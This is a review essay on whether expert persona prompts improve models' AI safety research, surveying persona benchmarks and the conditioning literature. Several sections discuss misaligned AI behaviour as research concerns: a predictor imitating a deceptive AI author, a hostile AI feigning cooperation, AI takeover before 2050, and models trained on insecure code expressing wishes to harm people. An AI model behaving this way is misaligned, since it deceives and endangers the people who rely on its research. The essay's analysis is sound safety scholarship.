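# Can language models given a researcher's persona produce useful AI safety research?

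## What a persona prompt does, and what would count as useful safety research

A persona prompt assigns a language model a role or identity before giving it a task. "You are an experienced tax lawyer" is a persona prompt, and so is "answer as a sceptical reviewer would". Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have recommended the technique in their official guidance, according to Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*. Some people now use it to get ideas for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

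Suppose a user tells a model that it is a veteran researcher in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue what their developers intend. The user then asks for a containment proposal, a plan for limiting what an AI system can reach or affect. A minute later, the model has written two fluent pages that describe what could go wrong, propose a named scheme, list assumptions and discuss limitations. This example is invented, but Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found enough requests of this form in logs of real conversations to build an experiment from them.

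Whether the persona improved the proposal is a separate question from whether the proposal is good. Telling the model that it is a veteran researcher might turn a hopeless proposal into a merely weak one, or add nothing to a proposal that was already excellent. The user cannot tell what the persona contributed by reading the two pages more closely, because that requires a comparison with what the same model would have written without the persona, which the user never generated.

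### How a model comes to play a role

A language model is a large neural network that produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers adjust the network until it can accurately continue books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that accurate prediction requires much more than grammar. For example, continuing a worked multiplication requires a method for multiplying, and continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama. They call the characters that a network learns to simulate in this way "personas".

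Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training to match a written specification of how the model should behave. Users who assign the model no role then interact with a default character that researchers call the Assistant.

Developers often put a persona prompt in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages, but a user can also type it into the chat. Either way, it gives the model more text to predict from without changing the trained network. A phrase like "veteran alignment researcher" contains no facts about containment, so any benefit has to come from making better use of the knowledge and abilities the model already has.

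Anthropic has changed its advice on what giving a model a role does. Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, recommends a role because it focuses the model's "behavior and tone". An older guidance page also promised "enhanced accuracy" and gave the example of a software licensing contract. Without a role, the model described the agreement as standard in its summary, but when given the role of general counsel at a large technology company, it advised against signing.

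The prompt with the role also said that the software was for the company's core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion. Either addition could have produced the warning, so the comparison doesn't show that the role did. Isolating the role's effect requires a no-persona baseline, in which the same model does the same task with the role removed and everything else unchanged.

Ji and colleagues built such a baseline. They took conversations in which a user assigned a role and then set a substantive task, and rewrote each in two versions that differed only in the role. They ran eight models on both versions. An LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) marked most aspects of the answers, using the same checklists for both versions. Three human annotators scored a sample and agreed with the judge about as well as with each other.

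Expert depth, which includes weighing trade-offs and noticing edge cases, rose in seven of the eight models, by 1 to 20 percentage points of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score hardly changed. One task asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Adding the words "as a data scientist" turned a generic answer into one that covered the scarcity of septic patients in the data and the possible danger of aggressive fluid treatment after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

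Playing a role lowered every model's compliance, by 17 to 30 points, with explicit instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. Answers written in a role also tended to contain more specifics that nothing in the conversation supported. When the researchers sorted 321 such failures by hand, about a third were statistics and a quarter were named people, products or institutions. These extra specifics seem to be a side effect of longer and more elaborate answers, since the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length.

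It is unclear whether the answers were also more correct. When judges from other model families rescored a sample, the gain in depth held up, but correctness scores rose with some families and fell with others. This is a concern for the veteran alignment researcher persona, because the role probably makes a proposal read more like a specialist's, and that is the quality most likely to persuade a reader who cannot check the rest.

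### Four uses of a role

The word "persona" covers several practices. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates role-playing, where the model is given a persona, from personalization, where the model adapts to its user's persona. Giving a model a researcher's persona to produce research is role-playing, and people do it in four main ways.

The most common kind of persona is the generic expert, which assigns professional expertise without naming anyone, such as "a senior alignment researcher" or "a security engineer". People use it in the hope that the title will draw out knowledge or habits of thought that the default Assistant leaves unused. There is some evidence of an effect on creativity tests. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which personas such as "natural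 scientist" scored 4.23 for novelty, against 4.1 for generic roles, with a wider gap on the quality of the answers. However, a language model did the scoring, and a general creativity test is quite different from research.

An adversarial persona asks the model to act as a critic, a sceptic or an attacker of an idea. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, including eight subject experts, a critic and a safety monitor. A critic usually raises objections to somebody else's proposal, so evaluating its work means checking whether those objections are valid.

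Some systems combine roles into a team. One copy of a model reviews the literature, another proposes hypotheses and a third designs experiments, or several copies argue while another judges. VirSci, one of the systems that Shahhosseini and colleagues describe, has brainstormers, critics and judges that debate in rounds. A team calls the model many times, and the extra attempts and revisions may improve an idea whatever roles the copies have. A fair no-persona baseline therefore needs the same number of calls and the same chances to revise, but without the roles.

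Finally, a user can ask the model to act as a named person, such as a well-known alignment researcher whose essays were probably in the training data. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, groups real people with fictional ones as "character personas" and warns of character hallucination, in which the model shows knowledge or behaviour that does not fit the person. Likeness to the researcher is a different standard from research quality, because a faithful imitation may reproduce the researcher's mistakes. The model may also produce a sound idea that the researcher would never have had.

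### What safety research covers, and how much of it a score can settle

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets out two aims on its funding page, *Our priority research areas*. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, which includes containment. The second is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, covers a wider range of research, from assessing risks, to building trustworthy systems and controlling them, to making society more resilient when prevention fails. Its priorities include measuring sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is harmful, and designing evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

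These problems differ widely in how easily anyone can tell a good answer from a bad one. To test whether a training method reduces sycophancy, for example, researchers can write several hundred questions in which the user states a false belief, then count how often the model agrees before and after the training. They can hold out some of the questions so that nobody tunes the method to them. This is an outcome-gradable task, meaning that an objective score can measure its success. Somebody still has to judge whether the questions capture the kind of sycophancy that hurts people, but two teams that run the same count should get much the same number.

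Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls work of this sort "number-go-up" and distinguishes it from normal science and conceptual research. In normal science, reviewers ask whether an experiment supports a hypothesis or whether a proof is correct, and people have a fairly good record of answering such questions. In conceptual research, experiments and formal methods can't settle the questions, so people have to rely on thinking about them. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy and futurism, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. He places much of alignment research, but not all of it, in normal science.

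*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if it has clear evaluation criteria and fuzzy if it does not. Fuzziness alone need not matter much, since people can recognise a picture of a bus without being able to write down exactly what makes it one. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also *systematically* flawed, so errors in the work can survive review. Adding more reviewers does not average out the error if they tend to err in the same direction.

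Most containment proposals fall at this far end of the range. A limit must hold for systems more capable than any that researchers can test today, and they cannot safely test it by letting a dangerous system try to break it. They therefore work with substitutes, mainly weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues observe that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' written reasoning frequently shows what they intend or their actions are plainly deceptive. A limit that works on these models may fail on a system whose misbehaviour is harder to detect.

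A more capable system also has more strategies available to it, including some that the designers of the limit never considered. Scientists usually correct bad judgement by trying something, watching it fail and revising, but they are much less able to do this when the failure could be a catastrophe.

Parts of a containment proposal can still be graded. Engineers can measure whether a limit stops today's models from taking specified actions, and they can sometimes prove that a component behaves as designed under stated assumptions. AI agents that run alignment experiments by themselves have also worked largely on problems with a metric so far. But using such measurements and proofs to support a claim about a stronger system requires judgement that can't be scored. Carlsmith is relatively hopeful that a great deal of checkable work could improve people's ability to make these judgements. Bowkis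 and colleagues doubt that existing methods for supervising them are adequate. Whichever view is right, doing well on the sycophancy question doesn't show that a model can answer the containment question.

### Novelty, soundness and usefulness

"Is the proposal any good?" is really several questions, and a proposal can pass on one and fail on another.

An idea has novelty if it is not already in published work or current practice. Human reviewers check this by searching and by drawing on what they know. There are automated measures as well. One that Shahhosseini and colleagues describe converts the idea and a body of earlier abstracts into vectors that represent their meaning, and takes the average distance from the idea to its five nearest neighbours:

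$$HD = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \lVert v - a_k \rVert$$

Here $v$ is the vector of the idea and $a_1,\dots,a_5$ are the vectors of the five most similar abstracts. A larger value suggests a newer idea. But the measure makes ideas in crowded fields look less novel than ideas in sparse ones. It also doesn't account for safeguards that companies already use but have never written up, which may be a serious gap for containment.

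Soundness means that the argument holds and the method does what its author claims under the stated assumptions. For some ideas, the best check is to run them as real experiments instead of rating them on paper. Shahhosseini and colleagues also distinguish ideas that sound plausible from ideas that work. The stated assumptions matter a great deal for containment, because a proposal can be valid and still assume away the difficulty, for example by supposing that the system will never look for a way around its limits.

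That proposal would fail on usefulness. An idea is useful if carrying it out would reduce a risk, or answer a question about one, enough to justify the resources required. Cutting a system off from networks it doesn't need is sound and often useful but not novel, while an elaborate new scheme with a false step in its reasoning is novel but neither sound nor useful. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, roles raised expert depth, which doesn't directly measure soundness, novelty or usefulness.

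Imitation of research is output that has the form and vocabulary of research but fails when someone checks its novelty, soundness or effect. It does not matter who or what wrote the text. If the veteran researcher's two pages contain a new and valid idea that helps, they are research, however odd the prompt. A report of a failed experiment is also research if it claims no more than what happened and the result is worth knowing.

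People also produce work that fails these checks, often in good faith. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without evidence for it. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, has corrected such errors less reliably. Some proposals by human alignment researchers would presumably fail as well, so we learn little from counting a persona's bad ideas until someone applies the same checks to human proposals.

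## The theoretical case for and against simulating alignment researchers

The hope that giving a model a researcher's title will improve its research rests on an account of what language models do. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, set out an influential version of this account. The essay is about base models, which have gone through pre-training but not post-training. A base model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it has to continue a crank's theory of gravity as convincingly as a physicist's lecture.

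janus calls the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and compares the network to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, since the same laws govern the student who passes. Similarly, a wrong answer shows only that one simulated character got the question wrong. A different prompt might produce a character who gets it right.

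Pre-training also rewards realistic text rather than correct text. If most people who discuss a question get it wrong, the best prediction is a wrong answer. To get the right answer, a user has to write a prompt that the right answer would probably follow. janus quotes a Reddit user who told a model to simulate "a supersmart version of itself" and got the correct answer straight away.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script. In their example, a game of twenty questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot never settles on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, the persona prompt "veteran alignment researcher"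 rules out many characters but still allows veterans who range from brilliant to mediocre, and a regenerated answer may come from a different one.

### The arithmetic of selecting an author

A short formula captures this picture:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, role})=\sum_{\text{authors}}P(\text{author}\mid\text{question, role})\times P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, author})$$

The first factor is how strongly the prompt points to each kind of author, and the second is how likely that author is to give the answer. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version, in which the hidden variable covers who the speaker is and also their emotions, beliefs and goals.

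Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts answer a type of question correctly 80% of the time and everyone else 40% of the time. If a model without a role imitates experts in 20% of its answers and everyone else in the rest, it is right $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.4=48\%$ of the time. A role that raises the expert share to 90% raises accuracy to $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.4=76\%$. But if the expert share was already 95%, a role that raises it to 99% only raises accuracy from 78% to 79.6%.

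Accuracy can't exceed 80% at any expert share, because the role only selects skill that the model already has. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) similarly describes role prompts as making the model favour the simulacra that suit a task, all of which it already contains. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model that names France as the World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. Telling that model that it is a football journalist wouldn't correct its answer.

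The small gain from 78% to 79.6% may be closer to what happens with current assistants. Developers use post-training to make the default Assistant accurate and knowledgeable, so they may have already done most of the selecting. An effect that small is also hard to detect. If the answers are independent, an experimenter needs more than 5,000 answers under each prompt before a 1.6-point difference reaches two standard errors. A user who tries a role on ten questions will learn almost nothing about its effect, and even the controlled experiments in the next section need many questions to detect an effect of this size.

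Research differs from these questions because even experts usually fail at it. Suppose an expert finds a sound new containment idea in one attempt in a hundred, and anyone else in one in a thousand. If the persona raises the share of expert attempts from 0.2 to 0.9, the success rate more than triples, from 0.28% to 0.91%. The user still gets over a hundred failures for every success, and most of those failures now read like an expert's work.

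### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the role affects the answer only by changing the simulated author. A role can also change an answer's length, format or level of detail, as it did in the experiment by Ji and colleagues, and those changes may help or hurt whoever the simulated author is. The question also gives evidence about who is likely to answer it. A precise question about sandbox escapes, in the vocabulary of security engineers, already suggests an expert reply, so the role adds less information.

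The 80% ceiling is also uncertain because the model produces an imitation of an expert, which may be worse or better than the original. Marks and colleagues explain some strange mistakes, such as the statement that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as the network's failure to portray a competent character well enough. But an imitation could also be better than any one expert, because the network has learned from all of them. *Simulators* cites the Decision Transformer, a system that learned from random behaviour and still matched the best results in its field. According to janus, a simulated character's ability is limited by the power of the model, not by the ability of the people in its training data.

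Another problem is that a finished article presents ideas in a different order from the one in which people discover them. janus doubts that asking a model to predict a solution to alignment from 2,000 years in the future would work, partly because writing the article from top to bottom is a poor way to solve an open problem. If the model commits to an answer too early, the rest of the text only rationalises it. janus would rather prompt for a truth-seeking process than for its final product. On this view, the prompt "work through the ways this limit could fail before proposing anything" is likely to help more than "you are a world expert".

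### Asking for alignment research by conditioning

Some alignment researchers reasoned from the simulator account that if a model can predict what people would write, it might also predict alignment research they have yet to write. In a method they call conditioning, they give the model some text and sample what would follow if that text were real.

Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) starts with a now-familiar persona prompt, "I am Alice, the world's best alignment researcher." Jermyn assumes a model far better than any that existed then, one that can predict real text accurately whatever it is conditioned on. He also supposes that Alice does well on a benchmark of alignment tasks. Even then, the user doesn't know which Alice is answering. She may be a capable and helpful researcher, a hostile AI pretending to cooperate, or a person who sincerely believes she is the world's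 best and happened to score well.

That last character, whom Jermyn calls Confused Alice, is a problem for every expert persona. The role in the formula is supposed to shift weight towards actual experts, but the words of the prompt only point to people who claim to be experts. Jermyn proposes adding evidence of Alice's skill, which an ordinary persona prompt lacks. One version of the prompt includes 132 theorems with Alice's correct proofs. Another includes the claim that she has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed the solutions. This evidence makes an overconfident Alice less likely, to the extent that skill at mathematics goes with skill at alignment.

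Jermyn also proposes simulating a more patient civilisation. The prompt describes a world that bans research on machine learning capabilities in 2000, controls all but the simplest computer chips and spends 2% of its economic output on alignment. In the year 4000 its researchers publish a textbook with proofs, and others spend a century checking it. The prompt stops at the start of the textbook, leaving the model to write it. Users could generate several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and run the proofs through their own checkers.

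One commenter doubted that a model would simulate two thousand years of research to produce a textbook based on it. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds. A language model might likewise produce text that looks like such a textbook without doing anything equivalent to the research. Jermyn himself says that the argument relies heavily on the assumption that the model stays accurate under any condition.

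Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) developed the approach at much greater length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They call it the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of large language models. They think developers are more likely to succeed in training a model that really pursues prediction than one that pursues a more complicated goal, because prediction is a simple objective. They also expect text by humans, even very unusual humans, to be fairly safe to read. Both reasons depend on the model being a predictor, rather than an agent with its own aims that behaves like a predictor during training.

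Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version on GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the output opened with regret that no single solution exists. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, after the Alignment Research Center, a well-known research group. The new output was presented as a full solution, with "a set of principles and strategies for designing and deploying AI systems". They point out that they had obtained a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment, and couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. The passage they print contains no solution. Adding the prestigious name changed what the text claimed, and it is easy to mistake that change for an improvement in the research.

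Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that the models of the time made real predictions about the future. GPT-3.5 tended to write from the present day even when the prompt gave a later date. Another model often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even though it had classified the same articles as authentic when they had earlier dates. Yet it classified a report about midterm elections in a year that had none as authentic. A request for "a paper from 2050" may therefore produce what somebody today would write under that heading. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could fix this by training on text in chronological order, or by labelling every document with its date and web address.

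### When the likeliest author is an AI

Some of the dangers Hubinger and colleagues list would mainly make the output useless. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or an April Fools' joke, and a predictive model might continue it as either. The model might also recognise an implausible prompt as a prompt and write more of it. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve that problem anyway, because a model that only extends its prompts isn't useful.

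They worry most that the predictor will imitate another AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. As AI systems improve, the same becomes true of other work, so asking for better research makes the predictor less likely to imitate a human author. If the most likely author of a brilliant alignment paper is a deceptive AI, a good predictor will produce the paper that such an AI would write. This would be dangerous even if the predictor weren't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to trust a person who was doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

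*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) shows how the risk grows with the size of the request. It assumes that a manipulative AI could bring about any situation the prompt describes, so the probability of the situation is 1 if such an AI exists. If the probability without one is $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds of manipulation after the prompt}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1}{x}$$

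If the model starts with odds of 1:1,000 that a manipulative AI is at work, a situation with a 1 in 10 chance of arising naturally raises those odds to 1:100, and a situation with a 1 in 1,000 chance makes them even. Modest requests are therefore much safer than ambitious ones. This calculation is close to a worst case, because it assumes the AI can arrange any situation.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predicting future research is fairly safe if misaligned AI was unlikely to take over anyway, but dangerous if a takeover was likely. Unless somebody finds a way to condition the model that avoids this problem, the method works only when it isn't needed. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* is more optimistic. It rates the risk from simulation as very low at the time and recommends accepting some of it to reduce other risks, such as running out of time.

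### Wentworth's objections

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls simulating alignment researchers easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". He grants that the simulations should do about as well as the researchers, and possibly better if they run faster. He also assumes that the model faithfully pursues its training objective. His objections concern what happens when someone asks the model for research.

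Ideally, a faithful copy of a researcher's mind would work for a long time in a stable and supportive environment. In practice, people propose prompting a language model for a 2050 post by the alignment researcher johnswentworth. The copy would do the research, whereas the model would only predict a document, based on the probabilities it assigns to real-world events before 2050.

A model asked to predict a future post by Wentworth must generalise well beyond its training data, because the aim is to get ideas that nobody has had yet. A model that generalises too little will repeat what Wentworth has already written. One that generalises too well might correctly predict that AI takes over before 2050, and would then produce what a vastly superhuman AI would write under Wentworth's name. Nobody knows whether the gap between these failures is wide enough to be useful. Requesting a post from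 the near future is safer, but such a post would add less to what people already know.

Wentworth argues that a prompt can't simply stipulate a world without an AI takeover, because it works as evidence. A low barometer reading is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. When a prompt says that humanity banned AI research in 2000, the model treats the statement like a reading and continues with whatever usually follows such a text, which may well be a piece of alternate history. Setting the fact directly, as a hand sets the needle, would require intervening on the network's internals. Researchers had done this for simple facts, but Wentworth didn't think they could do it for anything as complicated as a world in which alignment succeeds. Hubinger and colleagues write about sampling from "counterfactual" worlds, but they mean worlds in which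 somebody observed the text of the prompt, which is still conditioning on evidence.

Wentworth then puts the limitation in terms of bits. If the current course has a probability $p$ of ending well, a plan has to supply

$$\text{bits}=\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

of improvement. A 1-in-32 chance calls for 5 bits, because $2^5=32$. A one-in-a-million chance calls for about 20. With 20 bits to find, even the power to set facts inside the model might not be enough. If AI fails to take over in a world where takeover was almost certain, the likeliest explanation is something bizarre, such as an asteroid or a nuclear war, and an asteroid that wipes out humanity also puts an end to blog posts. Almost none of these worlds contain researchers working in peace. Wentworth concludes that imitating people can supply only a few bits, so it helps mainly when humanity is already close to success.

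If a language model reached human or superhuman intelligence next month and nobody could delay its release, Wentworth still thinks its user should prompt it for alignment research dated in the future, as an emergency measure. He thinks the user should start with dates not far ahead and read the results before going further, since they may contain warnings or a better plan. He doesn't expect this to work, but he knows of no better immediate plan.

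One commenter suggested simulating a researcher who repeatedly wakes up at the same moment, with written notes from all previous rounds but no memory of them. The research could then go on for years without the simulation moving into a future that contains a hostile AI, and the model could occasionally check its predictions with the real researcher.

Another commenter questioned the count of bits. A long list of specific days of rain and sunshine is extremely improbable, yet a model can easily simulate a world that matches it. The right weather in the right districts could even swing elections towards politicians who favour strict regulation of AI. The commenter conceded that the model might infer from the pattern that an AI had caused the weather. Even so, the reply shows that an improbable world is not necessarily hard to predict, whereas Wentworth treats improbability and difficulty as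 nearly the same.

A third reply pointed out that the model's output will shape the future it is predicting. If each use of the model doubles the chance of success, the only self-consistent prediction, apart from a zero chance, is certain success. Wentworth agreed that this was an important complication and said he had deliberately left it out.

The count of bits matters most for a plan to save the world by simulating alignment researchers. Someone who wants only one decent containment proposal doesn't have to condition on humanity's survival, but the objection about generalisation still applies, because a new idea is by definition absent from the text the model learned to predict.

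### How models represent personas

These arguments appeared in 2022 and early 2023 and mostly concern pure predictors. Marks and colleagues extend them to trained assistants with what they call the persona selection model. Pre-training gives the network a range of possible characters for the Assistant, and each training example then acts as evidence about which of them it is:

$$P(\text{persona}\mid\text{training})\propto P(\text{persona})\times\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{persona})$$

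Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is the response that the developers reinforce. This training shifts weight toward characters who would have given that response. It still leaves a range of characters, which a later prompt can narrow further.

This explains why a model's responses in unrelated conversations start to express a wish to harm people after it is trained to write insecure code. A person who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious in general. If the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the effect disappears, because writing it is then just following instructions.

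Researchers have also looked for personas inside the networks. In 2025 work described by Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found patterns of activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Strengthening a vector produces the trait. System prompts and further training shift the same vectors, as one would expect if both select among existing characters. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls the effect of training on insecure code and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The Assistant Axis study found that the default Assistant sits close to helpful, professional human characters in a part of the network's representations that exists before post-training.

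That last finding fits the idea that post-training has already done most of what an expert persona is meant to do. But most of this work concerns character and manner. A model may have an internal direction for sycophancy but not one for being right about containment, and a vector that makes it sound more like a scholar would not make it produce a scholar's results.

### What survives reinforcement learning

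Developers train current assistants with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers instead of predictions of the next word. The premise this has weakened most is that the model is a mixture of human authors. Kang and colleagues compared seven open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters before and after post-training, using five collections of real conversations and prompting the post-trained versions to simulate the human speaker. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the post-trained versions predicted their own text very well and human text much less well.

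Kang and colleagues conclude that a post-trained model's personality is largely independent of context, although context can still change things like the model's goals. Marks and colleagues leave more room for a prompt to change the character. Both accounts imply that a role prompt selects from a narrower range of characters in a post-trained model than in a base model. However, neither group measured research ability, and Kang and colleagues tested small models.

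An assistant is not a neutral predictor either. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin, with heads meaning a dice problem and tails meaning planning how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The argument that conditioning is comparatively safe assumed a model without such preferences, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether the argument applied after reinforcement learning.

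The evidence is mixed on whether a role can draw only on skill from pre-training. Some developers believe that post-training mostly brings out abilities the network already has. Marks and colleagues cite one study that supports this view, in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another that points the other way, in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Either way, a role's skill may now exceed that of the people who wrote the pre-training text, at least on tasks where developers could reward correct answers. On tasks that are hard to supervise, developers can only reward answers that graders approve of, and graders may approve an answer that sounds expert but is wrong.

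A researcher's role also has less influence on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) describes a simple form of this reasoning: propose an answer, say "wait", propose another and pick the best. This routine doesn't depend on a persona, though a persona can affect which answers the model proposes and which one it picks. For example, a friendly robot that wants to make coffee won't consider kicking a baby out of its way, or will reject the idea if it comes up. When a model works on a containment proposal, a researcher's role could likewise lead it to consider more attacks or reject a weak defence, but it may already do both without the role.

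The essay mainly warns of a more distant danger. No training text shows how a benevolent superintelligence behaves, so if reinforcement learning turns today's Assistant into a superintelligence, the network must extrapolate its character. Human values would develop differently as people became wiser, and the essay argues there is no reason to expect the network to arrive at the same values. One commenter objected that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either.

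Another commenter replied that developers needn't align a superintelligence directly, because they could build trustworthy AI safety researchers of roughly human ability and leave much of the remaining work to them. The training data contains plenty of examples of human researchers, so the network could learn the character from them. This answers the objection about values, but it assumes that a model with a researcher's character can also do a researcher's work.

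## Expert personas tested on questions with known answers

The simplest way to test whether an expert persona makes a model more capable is to give the model questions with known answers, with and without the persona, and compare how many it gets right. This way, nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds expert. Most careful experiments of this kind found that an expert title changes the score very little.

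### Early gains and a larger test

The first results were encouraging. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, reported that giving ChatGPT a role raised its accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, from 53.5% to 63.8%. For a task about coin flips, they had the model play the coin. But besides assigning a role, each conversation included a reply in which the model accepted it, and they thought the role helped partly by getting the model to reason step by step.

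Xu and colleagues (2023) used longer roles in *ExpertPrompting*. They had a model write a detailed description of a suitable expert for each instruction and then answer as that expert. When GPT-4 compared these answers with ordinary ones, it rated them better more often than worse.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which one. Several lacked a baseline without a persona, and one used a stronger model to process the persona's answers, so any gain could have come from that model.

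In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 roles on nine open models from four families. The roles were 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions on 26 subjects from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge. The researchers worded each role in four ways, some of which gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and some to its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer").

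None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy, particularly in Llama 3 70B. No role had a significant effect on two of the Qwen2.5 models. Roles that matched the subject of the question did only slightly better than roles that didn't, so a more fitting role is unlikely to make much difference.

Zheng and colleagues found a large gain when they chose the best role for each question after seeing the answers. Some of that gain comes from having many attempts. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses include the right answer $1-0.75^{10}=94\%$ of the time. To benefit in practice, a user would have to pick the right role in advance. The automatic methods they tried, including classifiers trained for the purpose, often did no better than picking a role at random.

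### Harder questions and irrelevant details

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models on harder questions from MMLU-Pro, a more difficult successor to MMLU, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Repeating the questions averages out the variation between attempts, but it can't make up for a small number of questions, because 25 attempts at one physics problem provide no evidence about other physics problems.

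Expert personas whose field matched the question had no significant effect on accuracy, except in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Personas of experts in the wrong field made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Low-knowledge personas, such as a layperson or a toddler, often lowered it.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models, of 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 21,575 questions. These made up 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and logic. They defined the advantage of a persona $p$ on a task $T$ as

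$$\text{Adv}(p,T)=M(p,T)-M(\varnothing,T)$$

where $M$ is accuracy and $\varnothing$ means no persona. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, this advantage was positive or too small to be significant on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B gained on 37% of tasks with moderately specialised experts and lost on none. With very narrow experts, Gemma 2 27B lost on 22% of tasks and gained on half as many. Expert roles never helped with physics or engineering, and sometimes hurt.

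Another model wrote some of the expert personas to suit individual questions. For a history question, the persona might be an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation. Each step in specialisation raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points on average, while the broad titles gave no significant gain. The narrow titles may help because they identify the question's topic. If so, a user could get the same benefit by describing the topic without assigning a role.

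The researchers also gave the models details that shouldn't matter, either one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. For each set of irrelevant personas $I$, they recorded the worst result:

$$\text{Rob}(I,T)=\min_{p\in I}\text{Adv}(p,T)$$

On some tasks, the worst result was almost 30 points below the baseline. This exaggerates the typical effect, because the lowest of twelve noisy scores will usually fall below the baseline even if names have no effect. However, names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly on average. An invented biography for the veteran alignment researcher could therefore make answers worse. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details made the largest ones more robust but hurt smaller ones.

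Hu, Rostami and Thomason compared three persona lengths in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* and also found that longer personas lowered accuracy more. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a persona may shift the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

On open-ended questions, the effect of expert personas depended on the task. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, where a language model scores answers out of ten. Expert personas lowered the average score by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in mathematics. They raised it by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and engineering, and 0.40 for reasoning. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science and engineering to a more structured format that suits the scoring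 model, not to added knowledge.

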